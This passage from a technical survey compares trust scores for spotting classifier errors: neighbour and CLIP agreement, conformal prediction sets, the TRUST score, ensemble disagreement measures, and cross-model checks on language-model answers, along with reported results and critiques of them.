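The neighbour trust score does better here than Jiang and colleagues' image experiments suggest. It beats softmax confidence on three of the six collections, though only slightly on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it trails by nearly 11 points. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the gap on ImageNet is 3 points, and the small lead on CIFAR-100 disappears.

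Agreement with CLIP gives the best score in five of the six rows, and it improves results on birds and food, where the neighbour trust score fails. On ImageNet, it adds about half a point to ordinary temperature scaling for the vision transformer, but otherwise gives no measurable improvement.

Deng and colleagues found larger gains on some altered images. When they tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on corrupted pictures, softmax confidence had an AUROC of .778, the neighbour trust score .820 and the version with CLIP .890. Adding a second foundation model raised this to .928. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the version with CLIP scored .792, slightly below softmax confidence at .794.

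The choice of foundation model matters a good deal. Deng and colleagues tested many and measured how accurately each one's features could classify the dataset by nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy correlated at .91 with how well the model helped detect the classifier's errors. The method therefore works best when the foundation model already separates the classes well, and a user could then consider classifying with the foundation model directly. They also found that models trained on the same data tended to give similar agreement scores even when their designs differed, so they recommend combining models with different training data.

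This method measures how much two models agree on which images are alike. The agreement score uses neither the predicted label nor the neighbours' labels. Both models could place a picture midway between the cats and the dogs, and agreement would be high even though the predicted label was close to a guess. The softmax part of the final score has to account for such cases. Pictures with low agreement often contained several objects, which suggests that the method partly detects images that are hard for any model to label.

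### Conformal prediction sets

A system can output several candidate labels instead of flagging a single label as doubtful. A conformal prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the true label, on average, at least as often as the user requires, say 90% of the time. To build one, the user scores how badly the true label fits the classifier's output on each held-out example, for instance as 1 minus the label's softmax probability. With 999 held-out examples and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every label that scores no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee holds for any classifier, provided the new inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples.

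Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage", but this is unrelated to the share of predictions accepted without review, so "inclusion rate" is a clearer name. The 90% target is an average over all inputs, so if 90% of cases were easy, a system could meet it by including the true label in every easy case and in no hard one.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* shows that the shortfall in coverage is worst when the classifier is confident but ranks the true label low. That rank is unknown at prediction time, so the method uses the neighbour trust score as a stand-in and varies the cutoff with both the trust score and the softmax confidence. The trust score is a rough stand-in, with a rank correlation with the true label's rank of −.53 on ImageNet and only −.29 on a collection of scenes with few examples of many classes.

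The paper tests the method by grouping images by confidence and by the true label's rank, then averaging how far each group's inclusion rate is from 90%. On ImageNet this gap fell from 33.1 percentage points to 23.7, but the average set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4, which is a lot more for someone to read. Much of the growth came from how labels were scored. With a scoring variant designed to keep sets short, the gap fell by almost as much and the average set grew from 3.0 labels to 5.8.

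In a test on clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, the inclusion rate for the worst-served skin type rose only from 86% to 87%, which is within the margin of error. All these tests used confidence and the trust score together, so they don't show how much the neighbours contribute by themselves.

### TRUST: distance without neighbours

Harikumar and Rana's TRUST score has a similar name and also measures a distance, but it involves no labelled neighbours at prediction time. They assume that a large network gathers its training examples into many small, well-separated clusters in feature space, and they call the centre of a cluster a mode. A test image close to a mode should be a safe prediction. To find the mode without searching the training data, they alter the image itself. An optimiser looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes the network nearly certain of the label it has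 already predicted, by minimising

$$L(x + \Delta, \hat{y}) + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert_1$$

where $L$ is the loss for the predicted label $\hat{y}$ and the second term penalises large changes. The TRUST score is the cosine of the angle between the features of the original image and those of the altered one, so it is close to 1 when the features barely turn.

Harikumar and Rana's clearest comparison uses a single CIFAR-10 network trained with LogitNorm, which limits the size of the logits. Switching from that network's usual confidence to the TRUST score reduced the errors among accepted predictions from 9 per 1,000 to 6, averaged over all levels of coverage. Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the networks differed in accuracy. On ImageNet, they tested only 100 classes on which the network was 80 to 90% accurate. They did not include the neighbour trust score in their main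 comparison. Computing TRUST can take several seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor.

TRUST takes the label, the features and the estimated mode from the same network, so it is not an agreement score. If the network is almost certain that a dog is a cat, the optimiser has little to change and the score is likely to be high. A labelled dog nearby could lower the neighbour trust score in that case, but would not affect TRUST.

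## Agreement among the members of an ensemble

Two networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights will agree on most new photographs, but not all. If they disagree about a photograph, at least one is wrong, and the predicted label depends partly on the starting weights. If many such networks agree, the training data probably determine the predicted label. This is the argument for using agreement between separately trained models as a trust score.

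### Query by committee

Measuring agreement among models began as a way to choose training examples. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) considered a learner that requests true labels one at a time. They proposed requesting the label of an input that half of a committee of models labels positive and the other half negative.

Their simplest example is a guessing game. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and the learner can name any number and find out whether it is too high or too low. The committee is a set of guesses drawn at random from the interval where the hidden number could still be, and the learner names a number with half of the guesses on each side. With a large committee, this number is close to the middle of the interval, so each answer roughly halves the interval and gives about one bit of information. If the learner named numbers at random, more and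 more of them would fall outside the interval, and the answers would give no new information.

The same reasoning suggests that a label can be trusted when the committee is unanimous. Seung and colleagues assume that one of the possible models matches the true rule exactly. So if every model that fits the known labels gives a new input the same label, that label must be right. Real ensembles don't have this guarantee, because they contain only a few of the possible models and the true rule may not be among the possible models.

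In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011) used committees of models to choose training examples for a program that labels words by part of speech. They reason that if the training data clearly support one label, most models consistent with the data will choose it, so greater agreement means greater certainty. Even a committee of two greatly reduced the number of labelled examples the program needed.

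### Deep ensembles

The standard method for building an ensemble of neural networks comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several copies of one network, five by default. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the whole training set in a different random order. They average the copies' softmax probabilities for each class. The class with the highest average becomes the label, and that average is the ensemble's confidence.

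The ensemble's average confidence already includes some information about agreement. If two members both give "cat" .99, the average is .99. If one gives "cat" .99 and the other gives "dog" .99, neither class can average more than .50.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, for which every answer is wrong. As the researchers added networks to the ensemble, the averaged probabilities for the letters spread more evenly over the ten digits. Dropout, which produces different outputs from a single network, still gave some letters very high confidence. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. So agreement can be high on an input from outside the known classes if it resembles one of them.

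### Four measures of disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members. Member $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_m(k)$, and $\bar p(k)$ is the average over the members. Let $v(k)$ be the number of members that choose class $k$, and $\hat y$ the label whose trustworthiness is in question. The two simplest measures use only the votes, and vote entropy is higher when the votes are more evenly split:

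$$\text{vote share} = \frac{v(\hat y)}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{vote entropy} = -\sum_k \frac{v(k)}{M}\log_2 \frac{v(k)}{M}$$

The other two use the probabilities. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\log_2 p(k)$$

It is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have half each. One measure is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H(\bar p)$. The other, mutual information, subtracts the members' average entropy from it:

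$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose both models in one pair give (.5, .5), while in a second pair one model gives (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1). The averaged probabilities are (.5, .5) for both pairs, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 1 bit in the first pair and 0 in the second. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair, whose members give the same uncertain prediction, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the second, whose members predict different labels with certainty.

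*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) describes this as splitting the total uncertainty in two. The members' average entropy is the uncertainty that remains after choosing a model, and the mutual information is the uncertainty about which model to choose. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the mutual information also equals the average divergence between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by the sum of these divergences, which is the mutual information times the number of members, $M$.

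The next table applies the four measures to an invented ensemble of five members with two classes.

| Members' probabilities | Vote share | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five give (.90, .10) | 1 | 0 | .47 | 0 |
| All five give (.55, .45) | 1 | 0 | .99 | 0 |
| Three give (.55, .45), two give (.45, .55) | .6 | .97 | 1.00 | .01 |
| Three give (.99, .01), two give (.01, .99) | .6 | .97 | .97 | .89 |

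Mutual information and the vote-based measures treat the first two rows alike, although a calibrated ensemble would be wrong about 10% of the time in the first and 45% in the second. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan give the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A model that has learned this always predicts heads and is wrong 45% of the time, but more training can't improve it. Mutual information leaves out this kind of doubt, which makes sense for choosing the next training example but not for deciding whether to rely on a prediction. Kirsch and Gal (2022) similarly note in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that a model's predicted error reflects its total uncertainty, and disagreement is only one part of that. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is therefore usually safer than mutual information for finding errors.

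Vote entropy has a different problem, because it doesn't depend on which label is being scored. In the ten-prediction example, four of the five models support the lead classifier's label on prediction D, and the vote entropy is .72. On prediction G, none of the other four models support the lead classifier's label. If they all chose the same alternative, the vote entropy would again be .72. Vote share is .8 for D and .2 for G.

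### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, argue that comparing only the top labels loses too much. In their example, three models all choose the same class, two with a probability of .99 and one with a probability of .2. By their labels, all three agree. One alternative they tested is the Hellinger distance between the probabilities of two models, $p$ and $q$:

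$$\text{Hellinger distance} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\sqrt{p(k)} - \sqrt{q(k)}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance between two predicted distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no class in common. It is .44 between (.99, .01) and (.55, .45), which have the same top label, but only .07 between (.55, .45) and (.45, .55), which have different top labels. Comparing only the top labels would count just the second pair as a disagreement.

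Schirmer and colleagues formed all 171 pairs from 19 image classifiers and tested how well disagreement between the two models separated corrupted photographs from ordinary ones. They were not testing whether disagreement identifies wrong predictions. For the most severe corruption of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was .795 for top-label disagreement, .829 for softmax confidence and .835 for Hellinger distance, which compares the models' full probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the figures were .772, .775 and .796. Hellinger distance did slightly better than softmax confidence on both datasets, and top-label disagreement did worse.

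They also used disagreement to estimate a classifier's overall error rate on corrupted images without labels. Hellinger distance gave the best estimate for 17 of 22 corruptions, but they had chosen those 22 because disagreement on ordinary images was closely related to disagreement on the corrupted ones. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the median estimate was off by 8% with top-label disagreement and 10% with Hellinger distance. Neither experiment tests whether Hellinger distance picks out individual wrong predictions, so the evidence for using it as a trust score is indirect.

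### Making the members differ

Copies of a network that started from the same weights and were trained on the same examples in the same order would make the same predictions, apart from small numerical differences, so their agreement would be useless as a trust score. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and a random order of examples were enough to make an ensemble useful.

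Varying the training data is an older method. In bagging, each member trains on a sample of $N$ examples drawn with replacement from a training set of $N$. The chance that a sample omits a given example is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 37% for large $N$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse in experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They suggest that neural networks usually benefit more from extra data, and that bagging is useful for models with no randomness of their own.

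Members can also differ in their settings, their design or the measurements they use. McFadden (2025), in *Competence Measure Enhanced Ensemble Learning Voting Schemes*, trained two random forests to predict diabetes from a health survey. One used ten of the survey's measurements and the other used five, and they trained on different samples of respondents. They agreed on 72,070 of 76,411 test cases, or 94.3%. With only two classes, exactly one forest is right whenever they disagree, so checking the 4,341 disagreements would find every error that only one forest makes, but none that they share. As Deng and colleagues' results suggested, a different design may not make members much more independent if their training data are the same.

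There is reason to expect ensemble members to disagree on at least some confident errors. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) explains that training places few constraints on what a model predicts far from its training data, so different networks tend to make overconfident but different predictions there. This fits the theorem about ReLU networks, because the class a network predicts far from the data depends on its weights, and two networks can therefore assign probabilities near 1 to different labels. Averaging their probabilities then gives a lower confidence than either network has alone. Whether models share their errors on inputs close to the training data is disputed.

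### Check models trained to disagree

An ensemble trained in the usual way may repeat many of the classifier's mistakes. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) try to reduce this by training check models that agree with the classifier where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. Getting the check models to disagree with the classifier's mistakes is difficult, but getting them to agree with its correct predictions is fairly easy because they learn from the same labelled data.

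Their method needs the original training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It usually trains five check models and repeats these steps five times:

1. Each check model labels every test input, and the majority label is recorded.
2. Every input whose majority label differs from the classifier's label goes on a list of suspected errors, with the majority label as a provisional answer.
3. The check models train again on the original data and the list, with the list given a weight of .1.

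In symbols, each check model $h$ minimises

$$\text{average loss of } h \text{ on the training data} + .1 \times \text{average loss of } h \text{ on the suspected errors}$$

The repetition can help in two ways. Some of the provisional answers are right, so training on them makes the check models more accurate. Chen and colleagues also observed that the models became more alike on the suspected errors but still differed on the remaining inputs, where those differences could expose new errors. But a correct prediction can also end up on the list of suspected errors, and more training may then keep it there.

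They prove that the method finds most errors if three conditions hold: the check models are rarely wrong where the classifier is right, they keep disagreeing with it on the suspected errors, and they either label the remaining errors correctly or give different labels from one another. They tested these conditions on a classifier trained on ordinary handwritten digits and then applied to digits on coloured backgrounds. The check models were wrong on at most 3.4% of the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, and agreed with it on at most 0.7% of the suspected errors. On the errors not yet found, two check models disagreed with each other at least 27% of the time. If all the check models repeat the classifier's wrong label, the third condition fails and the method misses the error.

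Chen and colleagues formed the ensemble in two ways. In the first, they trained networks from different random weights. In the second, they trained a single network with an extra penalty that makes its features for the training and test data similar, and used snapshots saved during training as the check models. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged predictions that are wrong with the share of wrong predictions that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The table shows averages over 59 pairs of training and test sets, grouped by type.

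| Test inputs | Softmax confidence | Neighbour trust score | Single check model | Ensemble, random weights | Ensemble, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another source | .467 | .496 | .844 | .698 | .881 |
| Office objects | .281 | .401 | .605 | .715 | .767 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | .505 | .494 | .850 | .654 | .872 |
| Wild animals | .692 | .717 | .755 | .792 | .796 |
| Product reviews | .420 | .414 | .417 | .384 | .426 |

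The single check model is Proxy Risk, an earlier method that also matches features. On the digits and corrupted photographs, Proxy Risk did far better than the ensemble with random weights. Much of the gain on these inputs therefore seems to come from adapting the check models to the test data rather than from having several of them. On the office objects and wild animals, the ensemble with random weights did better than Proxy Risk. On the product reviews, no method clearly beat softmax confidence.

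F1 also depends on the threshold each method uses to separate trusted from doubtful predictions, so a low F1 for softmax confidence doesn't show that its ranking of predictions is equally poor. The method is also limited in practice because it retrains its check models for each batch. A hospital could use it to look for errors in a month of scans from a new machine, but not to check an urgent diagnosis for one patient.

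### Agreement over the course of training

A network's predictions can also differ from those it made earlier in training. Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023), in *United We Stand*, studied networks trained on data with some wrong labels. A network tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise the wrong labels later, which damages its predictions on new inputs. They found that separate networks often made different errors as a result, and that these errors persisted less during training than correct answers did.

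They save each network at several points in training, called checkpoints, and count the votes over all networks and checkpoints. With $N$ networks and $E$ checkpoints,

$$\text{agreement}(x, c) = \frac{\text{number of the } N \times E \text{ predictions for } x \text{ that are class } c}{N \times E}$$

Their trust score, the agreement margin, is the agreement for the label that wins the vote at the end of training minus the highest agreement for any other label. For example, three networks with four checkpoints each make 12 predictions in total for a picture of a car. At the last checkpoint, two networks choose "banana" and one chooses "car", so "banana" wins the vote. But over all the checkpoints, "car" has nine votes, "banana" two and "truck" one. The margin is 2/12 − 9/12 = −.58, a strong sign that "banana" is wrong.

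In the experiments, most predictions with a negative margin were wrong, and the vast majority of correct predictions had a positive margin. The results appear in histograms, with no AUROC, so the margin is difficult to compare with other trust scores.

They then used agreement to choose the label itself, picking the one with the most votes over all of training. The table gives the percentage accuracy with five networks.

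| Training data | One network | Majority vote at the end | Averaged probabilities at the end | Agreement over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% of labels changed | 85.4 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% changed | 67.7 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% changed | 43.5 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% changed | 51.1 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 69.7 |
| Clothing, about 38% naturally wrong | 65.1 | 66.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
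| Animals, about 8% naturally wrong | 86.0 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 87.4 |

The method helps most when many training labels are wrong. On the animal photographs, where about 8% of the labels are wrong, ordinary averaging did slightly better. The method's gains show that an ensemble's final vote can leave out useful evidence from earlier in training.

This method requires saved checkpoints, which rules out many classifiers obtained from others. Stern and colleagues found that a few evenly spaced checkpoints worked nearly as well as all of them. Even so, using four checkpoints from each of five networks means computing 20 predictions for every input.

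### DEGRE: learning when to reject

Confidence and disagreement may each help find errors that the other misses, but it isn't obvious how much weight to give them. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, train a small network to combine them. They run an ensemble on held-out medical images with known diagnoses and record whether it was wrong on each image, its highest averaged probability, and a number they call disagreement. The small network learns to predict the chance of an error from the probability and the disagreement. The system rejects a new image and sends it to a doctor if that chance is above a cutoff. They chose the cutoff to aim for 99% accuracy on accepted images and a rejection rate of 5%.

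They tested this on twelve collections of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and report detailed results for six. The table shows errors per 1,000 accepted predictions, averaged over all coverage levels. The standard ensemble ranks predictions by temperature-scaled confidence.

| Images | Standard, 3 members | DEGRE, 3 members | Standard, 5 members | DEGRE, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex (X-ray) | 2.8 | 1.8 | .9 | .8 |
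| SARS-COV-2 (CT) | 4.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Intracranial haemorrhage | 8.7 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 4.3 |
| Head CT haemorrhage | 45.0 | 18.2 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Brain tumour | .4 | .2 | .3 | .2 |
| Brain cancer | 1.6 | .3 | .2 | .1 |

DEGRE does better in every row, and Nguyen Hong and colleagues report an average reduction of 68% against the standard ensemble. Some of the largest gains are less certain. Every rejection rate for the head CT scans is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests a test set of only 30 scans. With five members, one method rejected no scans and was 90% accurate, so the ensemble probably made about three errors. Moving one of these errors up or down the ranking would change the result a lot.

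On the intracranial scans, the standard ensemble made less than three times as many errors as DEGRE when each had three members. The DEGRE paper emphasises a larger difference, about seven times as many errors, which comes from comparing DEGRE with three members to the standard ensemble with five. The standard ensemble did much worse on these scans with five members than with three.

DEGRE's abstract describes disagreement as variance, but the formula is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Two members that both give (.5, .5) therefore get the same disagreement score as two that give (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a yes-or-no task, this entropy is a fixed function of the ensemble's confidence, so it adds no information. If the haemorrhage tasks are yes-or-no, the disagreement score can't explain the gains on them. Mutual information would have been a better test of whether disagreement helps.

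Adding disagreement to confidence by a fixed rule reduced the errors on the head CT scans from 33.4 per 1,000 to 28.2, but increased them on the SARS-COV-2 scans from 5.8 to 8.1. The learned combination did much better on both, but it has to learn from the ensemble's mistakes on held-out images, which are few when the ensemble is very accurate. Nguyen Hong and colleagues warn that performance depends on the quality of those images and may fall if new data differ from them.

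### How many members?

Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the error rate on ImageNet with up to ten networks:

| Members | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | .959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | .867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | .836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | .809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | .789 |

On both measures, five networks gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that ten gave. These figures are for the averaged prediction, though, and a vote share may need more members to be useful.

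With five members, the vote share of a label that at least one of them chose can only be .2, .4, .6, .8 or 1, so many predictions tie. In the ten-prediction example, all five models agree on A, B, E and F. Of these, only E is wrong, but the vote share doesn't show which of the four to check first. If an ensemble is unanimous on 90% of inputs, a team that wants to accept only the most reliable 80% needs another way to choose among the unanimous predictions. The averaged probabilities can break most of these ties without extra computation.

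A vote share from five models is also a rough estimate. Suppose that 80% of all the networks the same training process could produce would choose a certain label. If the members are independent draws from that process, all five choose it with probability $.8^5 = .33$. So the vote is unanimous about a third of the time, even though one network in five would disagree. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of the possible networks would choose the label, the standard error of the vote share is

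$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{M}}$$

For $q = .8$, this is .18 with five members and .04 with a hundred. Few users have the computing resources for a hundred large networks, and a single larger network may be a better use of the same computation.

More members make the estimate of $q$ more precise, but $q$ itself may be high for a wrong label. In Stern and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed, adding networks stopped helping once a majority vote at the end of training reached 84.2% accuracy. Five networks reached 90.0% when votes from the whole of training were counted. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels changed, the majority vote of the larger ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 77.3% against 76.6%.

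## A second language model as a check on the first

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it acts as a classifier with the labels A to D, and two models agree if they choose the same letter. Other answers are harder to compare, because "1941" and "in December 1941" may mean the same thing. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) matches letters for multiple choice and, for mathematics, checks whether two expressions are equal. It uses the share of models that give the most common answer as a confidence score. For answers in ordinary sentences, a user has to compare meanings. Gorbett and Jana avoid this comparison by having the second model read the first model's answer instead of writing its own.

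### Reading the answer in one pass

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. It can also give probabilities to the tokens of a text that another model wrote. The method has three steps:

1. The first model answers the question, picking the most probable token at each position.
2. A second model, the checker, processes the question and the answer together in a single pass.
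3. The user reads off the probability that the checker gave each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it.

If the question is $x$, the answer has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $q$ is the checker's probability, then

$$\text{cross-model perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the checker gave to the answer's tokens. It is 1 if the checker gave every token a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit. A higher score means less reason to trust the answer.

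Suppose someone asks for the capital of New York State, which is Albany, and the first model answers "New York City". The checker assigns a probability of .02 to "New", .98 to "York" after "New", and .90 to "City" after "New York". The product is .0176 and its cube root is .26, so the cross-model perplexity is 1/.26, or 3.8. If the first model had answered "Albany" and the checker had assigned that single token .97, the perplexity would have been 1.03. Almost all the surprise in the wrong answer comes from its first token, and averaging in the two predictable tokens after it lowers the perplexity.

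The second score, cross-model entropy, is computed from the same pass. It is the entropy of the checker's probabilities (in natural logarithms), averaged over the positions in the answer. In the example, the checker puts nearly all its probability on "Albany" at the first position, so its entropy there is about .15, compared with 1.39 if four tokens were equally likely. The first model gave a different answer, so the perplexity is high even though the entropy is low.

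The difference is clearest when the answer is a single letter. The perplexity is then 1 divided by the checker's probability for the letter the first model chose. The entropy is the same whichever letter that model chose, so it measures how unsure the checker is about the question, not whether the models agree.

### Tests on seven small models

Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They paired the models so that the checker was always at least as accurate as the first model. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia, asked with and without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They compared the two scores with the first model's entropy and perplexity on its own answer. The table gives the mean AUROC over all pairs.

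| Questions | Pairs | Own entropy | Own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | .595 | .607 | .727 | .625 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 14 | .732 | .658 | .656 | .743 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 15 | .779 | .687 | .750 | .738 |
| GSM8K | 15 | .584 | .533 | .623 | .621 |

The checker helped most on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity beat the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. The clearest case is OLMo-7B, whose own entropy had an AUROC of .503, about the same as chance. Cross-model perplexity reached .822 with Llama-3-8B as the checker and .896 with Qwen-7B. Llama-3-8B is about the same size as OLMo-7B and only five points more accurate on these questions.

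Across the MMLU pairs, AUROC had no clear relation to how much more accurate the checker was than the model it checked. Gorbett and Jana suggest that different training matters more there than greater ability. On trivia questions with a passage, a larger lead in accuracy did help. Only six models supplied the answers on each dataset, so these correlations rest on few independent cases.

On trivia without a passage, the first model's own entropy, which doesn't require a second model, scored slightly higher on average than cross-model perplexity (.779 against .750). Cross-model perplexity scored higher in only 7 of the 15 pairs.

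The worst result came when Mistral-7B answered trivia questions that came with a passage and Qwen-7B checked the answers. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of .421, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of .847 on the same answers. Gorbett and Jana attribute the poor result to shared gaps in knowledge, since the two models were almost equally accurate.

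That is probably not the whole explanation. Qwen-7B did nearly as badly (.466) when it checked OLMo-7B, although it was 13 points more accurate. In both pairs the first model's own perplexity was also below chance, while cross-model entropy scored .766 and .843. Part of the problem may therefore be how perplexity treats these models' wording. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that perplexity can penalise the phrasing of an answer instead of its content. If the first model writes "The city of Albany" and the checker puts its probability on "Albany", the perplexity is high even though the models agree.

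Another difficulty with arithmetic is that the checker reads the first model's working as well as its final number. After a mistaken step, the checker may give the resulting wrong total a high probability. Scoring only the final number instead of the whole text lowered the mean AUROC over eight pairs from .663 to .618. It did help in some pairs, such as OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, where the AUROC rose from .748 to .854.

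### Comparing the two answers

The obvious alternative is to have the checker answer the question itself and see whether the two answers match. Gorbett and Jana compared this with their own scores and with two other methods. One is to ask the checker whether the first model's answer is right. The other, semantic entropy, takes ten answers from the first model, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, without using a checker.

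The next table covers only pairs in which the checker's accuracy was more than five points higher, so its averages differ from those above except on GSM8K, where every pair met that condition.

| Questions | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Asking the checker directly | Same answer or not | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | .749 | .628 | .518 | .756 | .611 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | .679 | .759 | .510 | .782 | .747 |
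| TriviaQA, no passage | .761 | .737 | .526 | .789 | .804 |
| GSM8K | .623 | .621 | .603 | .898 | .728 |

Comparing answers did better than either single-pass score on all four sets of questions, with by far the largest gain on arithmetic. The checker solves each arithmetic problem independently, so a mistake in the first model's working can't mislead it.

Asking the second model for a verdict on the first model's answers was nearly useless except in arithmetic, where it scored .603. Even that score is doubtful, because a separate test on eight of the pairs gave .463.

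Comparing answers takes more computation when the answers are long. The checker can read an answer of any length in one pass, but writing its own takes a pass for each token, up to 256 on GSM8K. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, the two methods take about the same computation and perform about equally well (.749 and .756). Single-pass scores therefore save the most computation on long answers, but they did worst relative to comparison on arithmetic, which had the longest answers in these tests.

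A high AUROC can also be less useful when the second model is much more accurate than the first. The best result on GSM8K was .985, for Llama-1B checked by Qwen-7B. Llama-1B was right on 37% of the problems and Qwen-7B on 90%, so anyone who already has Qwen-7B's answers would do better to use them. The .916 for OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B is more informative because their accuracies were closer, at 84% and 90%.

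A match is also a yes-or-no score, so all the matched answers tie, as predictions with unanimous votes do in an ensemble. The score's AUROC is the average of the share of right answers that the checker matches and the share of wrong answers that it contradicts.

### Self-consistency and other models

A user with only one language model can measure its self-consistency by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and seeing how often it gives the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 students collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its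 majority answer was wrong in 36% of them.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add answers from other models to catch errors that one model repeats. They convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity $s$ between two answers by the cosine of the angle between their lists. They then compute

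$$\text{own inconsistency} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between the first model's answers}$$

$$\text{total} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between the first model's answers and the other models' answers}$$

and define the cross-model term as the total minus the model's own inconsistency.

Suppose the first model gives the same answer every time, and its average similarity to the other models' answers is .3. The model's own inconsistency is 0, but the cross-model term and the total are both .7, so the total reflects uncertainty that self-consistency doesn't measure. On another question, the first model's answers vary, with an average similarity of .4 both to one another and to the other models' answers. The total is .6, but the cross-model term is 0, even though the answer is plainly doubtful.

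They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used ten answers each time, either all from one model for self-consistency or two from each of five models. Another language model judged which answers were right. The table gives the AUROC for seven of their ten tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Own inconsistency | Cross-model term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | .774 | .600 | .817 |
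| Questions from real users | .676 | .533 | .727 |
| Questions that need several documents | .582 | .654 | .733 |
| Conversation about a passage | .659 | .774 | .800 |
| Arithmetic | .617 | .529 | .651 |
| Common misconceptions | .533 | .541 | .557 |
| Summaries | .603 | .527 | .707 |

The cross-model term alone is weaker than self-consistency on four of these seven tasks, but the total is the best score on all seven. By the formula, the total equals the disagreement between the first model and the others. The results are therefore evidence against subtracting the first model's own inconsistency, a step that has the same drawback as mutual information.

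Some of the figures are based on very few errors. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 questions per task. In the conversation task, the models were 93 to 97% accurate, so each model's AUROC depends on three to seven wrong answers.

Adding other models helped more than taking more answers from the same model. On trivia, the AUROC of self-consistency rose from .71 to .76 when Mistral-7B gave 20 answers instead of 5, while a single answer from each of five models gave an AUROC of .87. Copies of the first model with random noise added to their weights helped less than models from other families. This fits Khan and T's finding that a more coarsely rounded copy added little.

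The cross-model term worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. If a question has one correct answer, the models' answers will be similar when they are right but will often differ when they are wrong. A news story has many good summaries, so two models can both summarize it well and still disagree.

### Weighting models by their record

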